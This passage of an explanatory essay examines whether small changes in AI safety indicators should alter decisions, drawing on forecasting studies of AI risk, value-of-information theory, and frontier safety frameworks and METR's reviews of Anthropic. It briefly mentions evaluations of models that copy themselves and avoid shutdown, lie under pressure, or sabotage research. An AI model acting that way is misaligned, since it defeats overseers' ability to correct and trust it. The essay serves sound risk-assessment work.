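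The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The best shared indicator was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each group, the estimates were:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
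|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining the pair's forecasts gives about a 22% chance that testers will find these abilities. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly a point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which the reduction is 5.35%.

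The table also shows that finding the abilities would make this pair disagree more. They expect to agree more only because the concerned participant would become less worried if testers had found nothing by 2030. Across the whole group, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance that testers would find them.

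Anyone who is nearly certain about a risk has to expect to stay nearly certain. If your estimate of the risk is 0.1%, for example, you can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that you will later raise it above 1%, because then your estimate should already be higher than 0.1%.

The groups also disagreed more about timing than about whether AI would eventually be dangerous. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. The median year in which the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Events before 2030 can't do much to settle that disagreement.

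Many popular indicators were uninformative. The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from whether the US economy grew by at least 4% a year, or whether the US government required testing of AI systems before release. For each group, the most informative event by 2030 would be people like themselves changing their minds. For example, if prominent alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group would lower theirs, but the median sceptic would not.

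Participants found more informative questions when each could pick their own. The best question scored 5.29% for the median concerned participant and 9.53% for the median sceptic. FRI's example of a 25% estimate comes from the 5.29% figure. Both figures are probably too high. Each person answered more than 30 questions, most of them in about ten minutes, and the highest of 30 rough answers is usually high partly by luck, as with the winning training method in the regressional Goodhart calculation.

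### Which way an event should move the estimate

It can be hard to tell whether an event should raise or lower an estimate of the risk. A disaster caused by AI suggests that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the interview study asked why experts thought extinction would be so much more likely after such a disaster. The institute answered that only four to six experts had considered each question, and that the concerned participants in the other study would become less worried after a series of deadly incidents.

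When the concerned group spent about an hour on the question, their median estimate was 17% if the incidents happened and 23% if they didn't. But they had also answered a ten-minute version, and there the incidents raised the median to 37%. The wording may also have differed, but an indicator isn't much use if the same group gives opposite answers about whether it raises or lowers the risk.

Vague wording causes similar trouble. A commenter on FRI's summary of the disagreement study wondered what it meant for a model to avoid being shut down. Renting servers from several companies and restarting from a spare copy might count, or the model might have to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder. People who imagine different versions of an event will disagree about its probability and what it would mean.

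### Whether the forecasters will update as they predicted

Nobody knows yet whether the participants will change their minds as much as they expected. An event can happen early, but a forecaster can't be sure that it won't happen by 2030 until that year is over. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking participants for new estimates once the 2030 questions resolve, and comparing those with the estimates they said they would give.

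Some surprises can be expected, because most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years, and McCaslin and colleagues found little evidence on how well people make conditional forecasts. Their superforecasters often began with impossible answers, in which extinction together with some other event was more likely than extinction itself. The survey prompted them to correct these, but the corrected answers could still be inaccurate.

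The best available check comes from an earlier tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, with 169 participants. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups had very different views of the long-term risk from AI, and this result doesn't help readers decide which group to believe.

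### The case against using these probabilities in policy

So far we have taken people's estimates as given. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use them at all. They don't object to researchers making such estimates or companies using them. But they think a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that nobody can justify a particular number for this risk.

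An insurer can justify its estimate of your chance of a car accident with data on thousands of similar drivers. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI. There is also no theory for AI comparable to the one for asteroid impacts. Asteroids have never wiped out humanity either, but physicists can work out how often large ones hit the Earth from the many small ones, and roughly how large one would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

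That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record, however good, is almost no evidence of how well they judge very unlikely events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who is the same except that they never go below 1%, and so would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. Yet if the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart confidently by the logarithmic score, a standard measure of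 accuracy.

That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters predicted the same events, about 110,000 forecasts would be enough, because much of the noise cancels out, as it does when a developer tests two models in the same situations. If all the events also had true probabilities below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. So researchers could find out whether someone habitually exaggerates small risks. They still couldn't know whether skill at judging rare floods or bankruptcies carries over to AI, which is the stronger part of the argument.

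Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons why the estimates could be too low, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could be confident of that. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, but the reader thought policies should also work well if the risk is high. Some measures, such as better security for model weights, might meet both conditions, but a government considering an expensive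 restriction still has to judge how large the risk is.

Another reader pointed out that the probability of a catastrophe already includes what people will do to prevent it. If we were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of one destroying us would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. Similarly, someone's estimate of AI risk could fall because they expect strict regulation, and the lower estimate would be a terrible reason to cancel that regulation.

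The writer Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to one-off events. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him, and object only that these estimates have so little evidence behind them. They seem right that a government shouldn't treat 3% as if someone had measured it. But officials who refuse to use any number still have to decide how much to spend on the problem, and that decision will reflect some rough guess about the risk. They would probably do better to state the guess, along with how much informed people disagree about it.

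### What to expect from ordinary indicators

Most of the events from the interviews and the weeks of argument scored below 1% for informativeness, and only a few scored above 5%. A routine test score is probably even less informative. A one-point fall in a behaviour score shouldn't noticeably change anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction. Someone whose estimate jumps after each new system card is probably overreacting, unless they can explain why the scores in it are so closely connected to extinction.

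The same score can be very informative about an outcome closer to what the test measures. A developer that wants to know whether a new model will delete fewer of its customers' files could learn most of the answer from a good test, because the test measures nearly the same thing and the developer can check the result within weeks. It therefore makes sense to name the outcome an indicator is supposed to predict and to judge the indicator on that.

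Testing for rare events may be worthwhile even if it usually finds nothing and so reveals little on average. The median sceptic saw only a 1% chance that testers would find models able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown, but would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold if that had happened.

Whether a shift in the estimate should change what someone does depends on the decision they face as well as the size of the shift. News that cut an estimate from 25% to 6% would be worth nothing to a government that would choose the same policy at either figure, and one of FRI's sceptics saw no policy difference between 1% and 25%. But a change of half a percentage point could matter a great deal to someone who was close to choosing differently.

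## When a small change should alter a decision

Suppose the developer whose behaviour score fell from 5% to 4% concludes that its new model is slightly less dangerous than the old one. Whether this should change its plans depends on how close it already was to choosing differently, and on how much better the other choice would be.

The decision value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after seeing the information instead of before. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, helped to develop the idea because they wanted businesses to be able to use probability theory in practical problems. They measured the value of information by how much it raises expected utility. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* contrasts this with Ronald Howard's measure from 1967, which is the most that someone should pay for the information.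 The two measures agree for a person who cares only about average costs, which we will assume here. In that case:

decision value = lowest expected cost when choosing now − average of the lowest expected costs after each possible result

The value of seeing a result is never negative, because anyone can ignore the result and choose as they would have without it. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, states a stronger theorem. If you lose nothing by postponing a decision until you see an experiment's result, and the result might change your decision, you are strictly better off waiting. If no possible result would change the decision, the experiment has no value.

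### Release or delay

Suppose a developer can release a model now or delay it for more safety work. Delay costs 1, a catastrophe would cost 100, and delay halves the risk of one. If *p* is the risk from releasing now, the expected costs are:

release: 100p

delay: 1 + 50p

These are equal when *p* is 2%. This is the switching point, the estimate at which the best option changes. The developer should delay if its estimate is above 2% and release if it is below.

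| Estimated risk | Cost of release | Cost of delay | Better option | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6 | Delay | 4 |
| 9% | 9 | 5.5 | Delay | 3.5 |
| 2.1% | 2.1 | 2.05 | Delay | 0.05 |
| 1.9% | 1.9 | 1.95 | Release | 0.05 |

A fall from 10% to 9% doesn't change the decision. A fall from 2.1% to 1.9% is only a fifth as large, but it makes release the better option. The developer gains little by switching, though, because its expected loss would be 1.95 if it delayed anyway, instead of 1.9. Two options are always nearly equal near the point where they tie, so responding to a small change that only just flips a decision can't gain much compared with what is at stake.

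Doctors face a similar choice when they don't know whether a patient is ill. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely the disease has to be before treatment is worthwhile. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their formula as:

treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

*B* is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and *H* is how much it harms one who doesn't. For our developer, the treatment is delay, and a model has the "disease" if releasing it would lead to catastrophe. If it would, delay lowers the expected loss from 100 to 51, so *B* is 49. If it wouldn't, delay adds a loss of 1, so *H* is 1. The threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

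Djulbegovic and colleagues add a version for patients known to be at risk of some event, such as another blood clot. The threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the proportion of the risk it removes. Delay does 1% as much harm as a catastrophe and removes half of the risk, so the threshold is again 2% (0.01/0.5).

In this version, the decision also depends on how much of the risk a delay would remove. If delay removed only a tenth of the risk, the switching point would be 10%, and a fall from 10% to 9% would justify release. So learning how much a delay would help can be as important as learning how dangerous the model is.

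The switching point also depends on whose losses count. A patient who especially dreads a drug's side effects should have a higher threshold for taking it. A developer that counts only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, because the rest would fall on other people, has a switching point of 20%. At an estimated risk of 10%, this developer would release the model, while a government that counted all of the harm would want a delay, even if they agreed about the evidence.

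An indicator's informativeness is a poor guide to its decision value. In the Forecasting Research Institute's example, an event that moves an estimate from 25% to either 6.2% or 29.7% is about 5% informative, but it has no decision value for our developer, which would delay at any of these figures. An indicator that is equally likely to move an estimate of 2% to 1.9% or 2.1% is only about 0.03% informative, but it has a decision value of 0.025 because it saves the developer 0.05 half the time.

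No indicator could be worth more to this developer than knowing for certain whether a release would end in catastrophe. At an estimated risk of 10%, the developer would otherwise delay, so this knowledge has a 90% chance of sparing it a needless delay that costs 1. The knowledge is therefore worth 0.9, and the developer should pay no more than that for tests that inform this decision.

Changing a plan can also cause losses, since the developer may have promised customers a date or assigned staff to other work. The better option's advantage is 50 times the distance between the estimate and the switching point, so if changing plans causes a loss of 0.2, the estimate has to be at least 0.4 percentage points (0.004) past the switching point to justify the change. A developer that planned to delay should keep to its plan until the estimate falls below 1.6%, and one that planned to release should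 do so unless the estimate rises above 2.4%. Between those figures, a change in the estimate shouldn't alter the plan, even if it crosses 2%.

### Deciding how much to spend

Some decisions are about amounts, such as how much a government spends on safety or how many people a developer hires to monitor its models. A slightly different amount is always possible, so it might seem that every small change in an indicator should alter the decision.

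Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe, *p* its probability if nobody spends anything to prevent it, and *s* the amount spent. If each extra dollar removes the same proportion *k* of the remaining risk, the expected cost is:

pL·exp(−ks) + s

This is lowest when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar:

s = ln(kpL) / k

The expected loss that remains is then 1/*k*, whatever the values of *p* and *L*, because a greater danger justifies more spending until the remaining loss is the same. (If *kpL* is less than 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending.)

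Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the risk is 10%, and each $1 billion spent removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, so that *k* is 0.1 per billion. The government should spend about $23 billion, which leaves an expected loss of $10 billion. If the risk then rises by a tenth, to 11%, it should spend about $950 million more.

If it doesn't, the remaining expected loss rises from 1/*k* to 1.1/*k*. If it does, the expected loss stays at 1/*k*, but the government spends an extra ln(1.1)/*k*, or 0.0953/*k*. Adjusting the budget therefore saves:

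(0.1 − ln 1.1) / k ≈ 0.0047 / k

That is about 0.5% of the remaining expected loss, or $47 million in this example. The saving is small because nearly all the benefit of the extra spending goes to paying for it. For small changes, the saving is roughly proportional to the square of the change:

| Change in the risk | Saving from adjusting, as a share of the remaining expected loss |
|---|---|
| Rises by 1% | 0.005% |
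| Rises by 10% | 0.5% |
| Falls by 20% | 2.3% |
| Doubles | 31% |

The third row shows the value of the developer's improvement from 5% to 4%, on the generous assumption that the danger fell in proportion to the score.

All this assumes that the government was already spending the right amount. Suppose it was spending only $5 billion. Another $1 billion would reduce the expected loss by about $5.8 billion, for a net gain of $4.8 billion, roughly a hundred times the saving from adjusting a budget that was already right. If a small rise in some indicator persuaded ministers to spend that billion, it would do a lot of good, but mainly by getting their attention, since the billion was worth spending before the indicator moved.

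### Whether the first bit of information is worthless

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that a small amount of information can have zero marginal value. Let θ be the quality of the information, with θ = 0 meaning that it reveals nothing, and let V(θ) be the best expected result for someone who has it. Under certain conditions:

V′(0) = 0

The first small amount of information then adds almost no value. But information that someone can ignore never does harm, so unless it is completely useless, its marginal value must rise at some point.

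Our government's budget is an example. Suppose its estimate of the risk is 10% and it can pay for an indicator that is equally likely to move the estimate up or down by a given amount. A better indicator moves it further, and each half a percentage point of movement costs $20 million:

| Movement in the estimate | Decision value | Price | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $12.5 million | $20 million | −$7.5 million |
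| 1 point | $50 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| 2 points | $204 million | $80 million | $124 million |

The weakest indicator isn't worth buying, but one four times as strong is well worth buying at the same price per unit. Radner and Stiglitz pointed out that people will therefore avoid buying small quantities of information and tend to specialise in producing it. For the same reason, a funder might pay for one thorough testing programme instead of ten superficial ones.

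Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, examine when the result holds. It depends mainly on two conditions. The best choice has to change gradually as beliefs change, and the information has to improve gradually from nothing, so that very weak information never changes beliefs dramatically. Chade and Schlee found several kinds of case in which the conditions fail and the first bit of information is valuable.

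One case is when a person is exactly at a switching point, where any change in their estimate would change their decision. If our developer's estimate is at the switching point of 2%, an indicator that moves it by 0.1 percentage points in either direction is worth 0.025, and one that moves it half as far is worth half as much. Because the value is proportional to the movement rather than to its square, even the weakest indicator is worth something at the switching point.

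Another case is when a weak source of information has a small chance of revealing the truth. Suppose the developer thinks the risk is 1% and plans to release. An investigation has a 1% chance of finding proof if the model would cause a catastrophe, and it never gives a false positive. Proof would lead the developer to delay, which reduces the expected loss from 100 to 51, so the investigation is worth 0.01 × 0.01 × 49, or about 0.005. An investigation with a 2% chance would be worth twice as much. Searches for deliberate sabotage might be like this, because most find nothing but one clear case could change a developer's plans.

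The result can also fail when people buy information as separate measurements, each with normally distributed error. The typical change in the estimate then grows at first with the square root of the number of measurements. If the value of the information grows with the square of that change, it is proportional to the number of measurements, and the first one is as useful as the next. However, Chade and Schlee give an example in which each additional measurement is worth more than the last, so buying information this way doesn't guarantee diminishing returns.

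Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion by letting people choose the best kind of information. When someone has a limited number of options and isn't at the point of switching between them, information that barely moves their beliefs is worthless. But he measures the amount of information by how far it moves beliefs on average, and a small average can come from a small chance of a big movement. The first small amount of information always has a positive marginal value if people get the signals that help them most, but almost never does if they get the least helpful ones.

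Suppose our developer's estimate is 10%. An indicator equally likely to move it to 9% or 11% has no decision value. An indicator with a 0.8% chance of cutting the estimate to 1%, and otherwise raising it very slightly, is about equally informative as measured by KL divergence. But its decision value is about 0.004, because it would occasionally save the developer an unnecessary delay. So a developer with a small testing budget should probably look for results that would be surprising and decisive, even if it doesn't expect to find them, rather than measure a familiar score slightly more precisely.

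### The case against reacting to small changes

These calculations support a sceptical argument about tracking small changes in AI safety:

1. Tracking an indicator is worthwhile only if it could change what somebody does.
2. Decision-makers have only a few options, which are very different from one another.
3. Each option remains the best one over a wide range of estimates.
4. So small changes in an indicator rarely matter.

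Much of this argument came up in an online discussion in January 2023. One participant asked which milestones in technical safety should affect plans for governing AI, and gave as examples a reliable way to measure dangerous capabilities and a tool that detects whether a model is trying to deceive people. Plans might also adapt to partial progress towards these milestones. A second participant doubted this, because governments may be so slow to respond that a plan has to work without much knowledge of current events.

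A third was more sceptical. Planning already had to distinguish between AI that becomes powerful soon and quickly and AI that does so later and slowly, but this person didn't expect specific metrics to change the plans much beyond that. They thought the same policies would probably work across a range of measurements, if policy worked at all. They also doubted that any technical milestone would persuade governments to act without an actual catastrophe.

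One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement went even further, seeing no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high". The two-option case shows how this could be right. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, and delay still caused a loss of 1 and halved the risk, the switching point would be 0.02%. People who put the risk at 1% or 25% would all choose to delay, and so would the median sceptic, at 0.12%.

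But that is a choice between only two policies. Suppose instead that a government can choose any budget, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and that each $1 billion still removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. The government should spend about $46 billion if the risk is 1% and $78 billion if it is 25%. The participant was right that both risks call for a large response, and that the response to a 25% risk needn't be 25 times as large. But the two budgets differ by $32 billion, so the government would want to know which estimate was closer.

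### Investigating before choosing

A developer rarely has to choose between release and delay without first being able to look more closely. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes a similar choice in medicine. If a disease is unlikely enough, the doctor should do nothing, and if it is likely enough, the doctor should treat it immediately. Between these two thresholds, the doctor should run a test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

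Suppose our developer can commission an investigation that costs 0.1. It would flag 80% of the models whose release would lead to catastrophe and, by mistake, 10% of the others. The developer would then delay a flagged model and release any other. If the model is dangerous, the expected cost of the decision is 0.8 × 51 + 0.2 × 100, or 60.8. If it is safe, the expected cost is 0.1. Adding the price of the investigation gives:

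investigate first: 0.1 + 60.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.2 + 60.7p

Investigating first is the best option if the estimated risk is between about 0.5% and 7.5%. At 2%, release and delay each have an expected loss of 2, while investigating first has an expected loss of about 1.4. This reduction of 0.6 is about twelve times the gain from switching between release and delay when the estimate fell to 1.9%.

The option to investigate also creates switching points. A fall from 8% to 7%, which would have made no difference before, is now a reason to investigate instead of delaying immediately. But the developer again gains only about 0.05 by responding to that fall. Most of the benefit comes from having the option. A developer whose estimate is 3% should investigate whether or not its behaviour score has just changed.

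Small changes are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for deciding whether to delay a release. If an audit reports 20 scores and the developer has time to follow up on only three, it makes sense to start with traits that got slightly worse and could do serious harm. Many of the changes will turn out to be noise, but reading a few dozen transcripts takes little time, so the developer can accept a lot of false alarms. It would need much stronger evidence before delaying a release.

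A researcher whose method seems to have lowered the score by one point is in a similar position, since the next step is only a larger test. For developers and researchers, investigating a small change is therefore a good answer to the sceptical argument.

A closer look at one model is less helpful to a regulator, because it would rarely settle what rule should apply to a whole industry. A funder can investigate more easily, for example by paying for an independent replication before giving a research group a large grant.

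### Adjusting budgets and releases gradually

Decision-makers can often adjust their choices in small steps. Funders choose the size of a grant, and developers choose how many people monitor a model and how much of its work they check. Releases can also be gradual. In April 2023, Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested releasing successive versions from a single training run, which would create "a continuum of incrementally-better AIs" instead of occasional large jumps (quoted in Willison, 2023).

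This makes small changes in behaviour possible, but it doesn't make them very valuable. Suppose a funder has set its budget so that the remaining expected loss is $10 million. If the risk rises by a tenth, the funder should increase its budget by about $950,000, but it would gain only $47,000 by doing so. The staff time spent deciding which grants to increase could easily cost that much. The sensible policy is probably to leave the budget alone until the risk has changed by much more, or to consider all the recent changes together at the next annual review.

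A developer can adjust more easily than a funder can. If it already samples a share of a model's work for human review, raising that share from 10% to 11% may take only a settings change and some extra reviewer hours. It could reasonably respond to smaller changes in the score than a funder would, as long as it doesn't mistake every fluctuation for a change in the risk.

### Small changes that add up

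It would be a mistake to ignore a long series of small changes, even if nobody should respond to a single one. Suppose a developer would release a model only if it estimated the risk at below 2%, and its estimate starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value with each new model. The estimate would be about 3.5% after ten models and would first drop below 2% after the sixteenth. A developer that had dismissed each change as too small and never updated its estimate would not notice that its decision should change from delay to release.

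In the budget case, the cost of ignoring changes can grow quickly. If the risk rises by a tenth ten times in a row, it becomes about 2.6 times as large. A government that never adjusted its spending would lose an amount equal to 64% of the original remaining expected loss, or $6.4 billion in our example, compared with $47 million for ignoring a single rise. The total is far more than ten times as large because each ignored rise widens the gap between actual spending and the right budget, and a wider gap makes the next rise more costly to ignore.

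This reply works for all four decision-makers. A regulator that takes two years to write a rule can still use ten years of measurements, and a funder can see whether a whole area of research has made progress since its last review. But the reply only supports recording small changes and looking at them together, not acting on each one. It also requires the measurement to stay the same, because a change in the test, or in how well models recognise the test, could produce a long, steady trend without any change in the danger.

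### Measurements that are part of a policy

Tracking can be worthwhile even if it never changes the tracker's mind. In the online discussion, the person who had asked about milestones replied that a measurement can be part of a policy, for example when a safety standard includes a test. If a government buys only AI systems that resist cheap attacks, it must measure what an attack costs, and developers have a reason to strengthen their safeguards before the government sees any results.

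This is the best reply for a regulator, because a rule is unlikely to change what companies do if nobody can check whether they follow it. The benefit comes from how companies respond to the rule, so it isn't counted in the value of information for the regulator's own decision. In our two-option case, the regulator might demand the same test whether it estimated the risk at 5% or 25%, and never learn anything that made it reconsider.

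The reply shows that a regulator may need an indicator, but not that small changes in one matter. If a rule sets a pass mark, a small change matters to a developer close to the mark and hardly at all to one far above it. A developer just below the mark also has a reason to game the test.

This reply is less useful to researchers and funders, since they usually can't require anyone to meet a standard. A funder that makes a grant depend on results is an exception, because this gives recipients a similar reason to improve the measured number or to game it.

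### Many users and enormous stakes

An indicator that would rarely change one organisation's decision may still change some decisions if thousands of organisations use it. For example, 1,000 companies might be deciding whether to adopt an AI system now or wait for a safer version. Waiting costs some companies more than others, so the accident risk above which a company should wait ranges evenly from 0% to 20% across the companies. If the estimated risk falls from 10% to 9%, about 50 companies should switch from waiting to adopting now.

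*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition on the information alone under which the first small amount of it is worthless to everybody. If the information fails that condition, the first small amount is valuable for some possible set of gains and losses. The publisher of an indicator might not know which users are close to a switching point, but in a large enough group some probably are.

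The total gain is still modest. The 50 companies that switch gain an average of 0.25 each, or 12.5 in total. If the estimate had fallen by only half a point, 25 companies would switch and gain an average of 0.125 each, or about 3 in total. Halving the change cuts the total gain to a quarter, just as it does for a single government adjusting its budget. This reply is therefore a reason for a funder to support a widely used index, whose benefits add up across many users. A developer with one decision to make has no more reason than before to react to a small change.

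Another reply is that a small gain can be worth a lot when the stakes are enormous. If a catastrophe costs $10 trillion, each unit in our two-option case is $100 billion, so the gain of 0.05 units from responding to a fall from 2.1% to 1.9% is worth $5 billion. A government would be foolish to ignore $5 billion just because it is a small fraction of the total.

However, this requires both options to be extremely expensive. The $5 billion figure assumes that delay costs $100 billion, which might be realistic if a government slowed down a whole industry. If delay cost only $1 billion and still halved the risk, the switching point would be 0.02%. Delay would then be far better at both 2.1% and 1.9%, so knowing about the fall would be worth nothing. Higher stakes make each percentage point matter more, but they can also move a decision-maker so far from the switching point that small changes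 don't alter the decision.

So this reply works for a government that is weighing an expensive restriction and is unsure whether the danger justifies it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant effort to restrain AI development, but accepts that people may learn things about alignment and the wider situation that make the available restrictions a bad idea, even while a significant risk remains. The government therefore shouldn't wait for the risk to reach zero before changing its policy. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* quotes a similar point from OpenAI, which wrote in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing its models could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans. The quoted passage doesn't say how large a shift this would take.

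Anyone close to a switching point might learn more by measuring something else. Suppose our developer estimates the risk at 2% but doesn't know whether delay would remove a quarter of it or three quarters, and thinks these equally likely. On average, delay would remove half the risk, so release and delay each have an expected cost of 2. If the developer learned which was true, it would release in the first case, at an expected cost of 2, and delay in the second, at an expected cost of 1.5. Learning this is worth 0.25, ten times as much as an indicator that moves the estimated risk to 1.9% or 2.1%.

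## Thresholds that tie an indicator to an action in advance

A company can decide how it will act on a test result before seeing it. Suppose our developer has promised to release a model only if it misbehaves in fewer than 5% of test situations. The old model, at 5%, fails, and the new one, at 4%, passes. That one-point drop determines whether the developer can release the model, whereas a drop from 9% to 8% or from 3% to 2% would not.

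Safety frameworks contain thresholds at which a company has announced in advance that it will change what it does, so small changes in an indicator matter a great deal near a threshold and not at all elsewhere. The company gives up some flexibility but gets some protection against its own wishful thinking, because a developer that has spent a year on a model and promised it to customers can easily think of reasons why a bad result doesn't count.

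### From a reading to a required action

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their account of a good framework, a company states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It can't measure that risk directly, so it chooses one indicator of how dangerous a model is and another of how well the safeguards work. If the danger indicator reaches a certain level, the safeguard indicator has to reach a matching level. If the company can't make the safeguards good enough, it stops developing or deploying the model until it can.

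Suppose a company will accept a one-in-10,000 chance per year that someone uses its model to carry out a mass-casualty attack. It estimates that a model able to talk a novice through making a pathogen would create a one-in-500 annual chance without safeguards. The safeguards then have to remove at least 95% of the risk, and the company has to say what test result would show that they do.

Hardly any real framework comes close to this. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure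 them. Nobody could use such a framework to work out the 95% in the example, or tell whether its thresholds were strict enough.

These scores describe what companies wrote, and the precision of a promise doesn't determine whether a company will keep it. But the wording increasingly has legal consequences. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them too vague to break.

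### A number or a judgement

xAI, which develops the Grok models, chose numbers for its framework of August 2025. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The model also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Anyone who has the results can check whether a model passes, and the company can't easily reinterpret them afterwards.

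The threshold is easy to apply but hard to justify, because it may have little to do with how much harm the model would cause. A model that lies in 49% of the MASK situations passes and one that lies in 51% fails, but few people would trust the first and not the second.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating research. But it acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on such assessments alone, it had committed at the launch of Opus 4.5 to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

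METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, but the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of it.

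METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any reports of the model automating an important field. A judged threshold has the advantage that someone can bring in better evidence when the original indicator turns out to be poor. But it would also let a company bring in whatever evidence favours release, so an outside reviewer is more important for a judged threshold than for a numeric one.

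### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI development. The worry is that each model will help build the next one faster, until people no longer have time to check the work or prepare safeguards. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a speed-up.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in a private version that METR read, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up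 of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. These judgements are consistent, because an early-warning threshold should be crossed while the danger is still low.

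METR published this review on 5 November, along with a broader study of Anthropic. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

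The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. These are the resulting estimates of the speed-up since October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
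| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |

If the threshold is 2, almost every row leaves it unclear whether Anthropic was above or below it. More data would narrow the interval in the second row, but data alone won't settle the range in the third, which comes from choices about method. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

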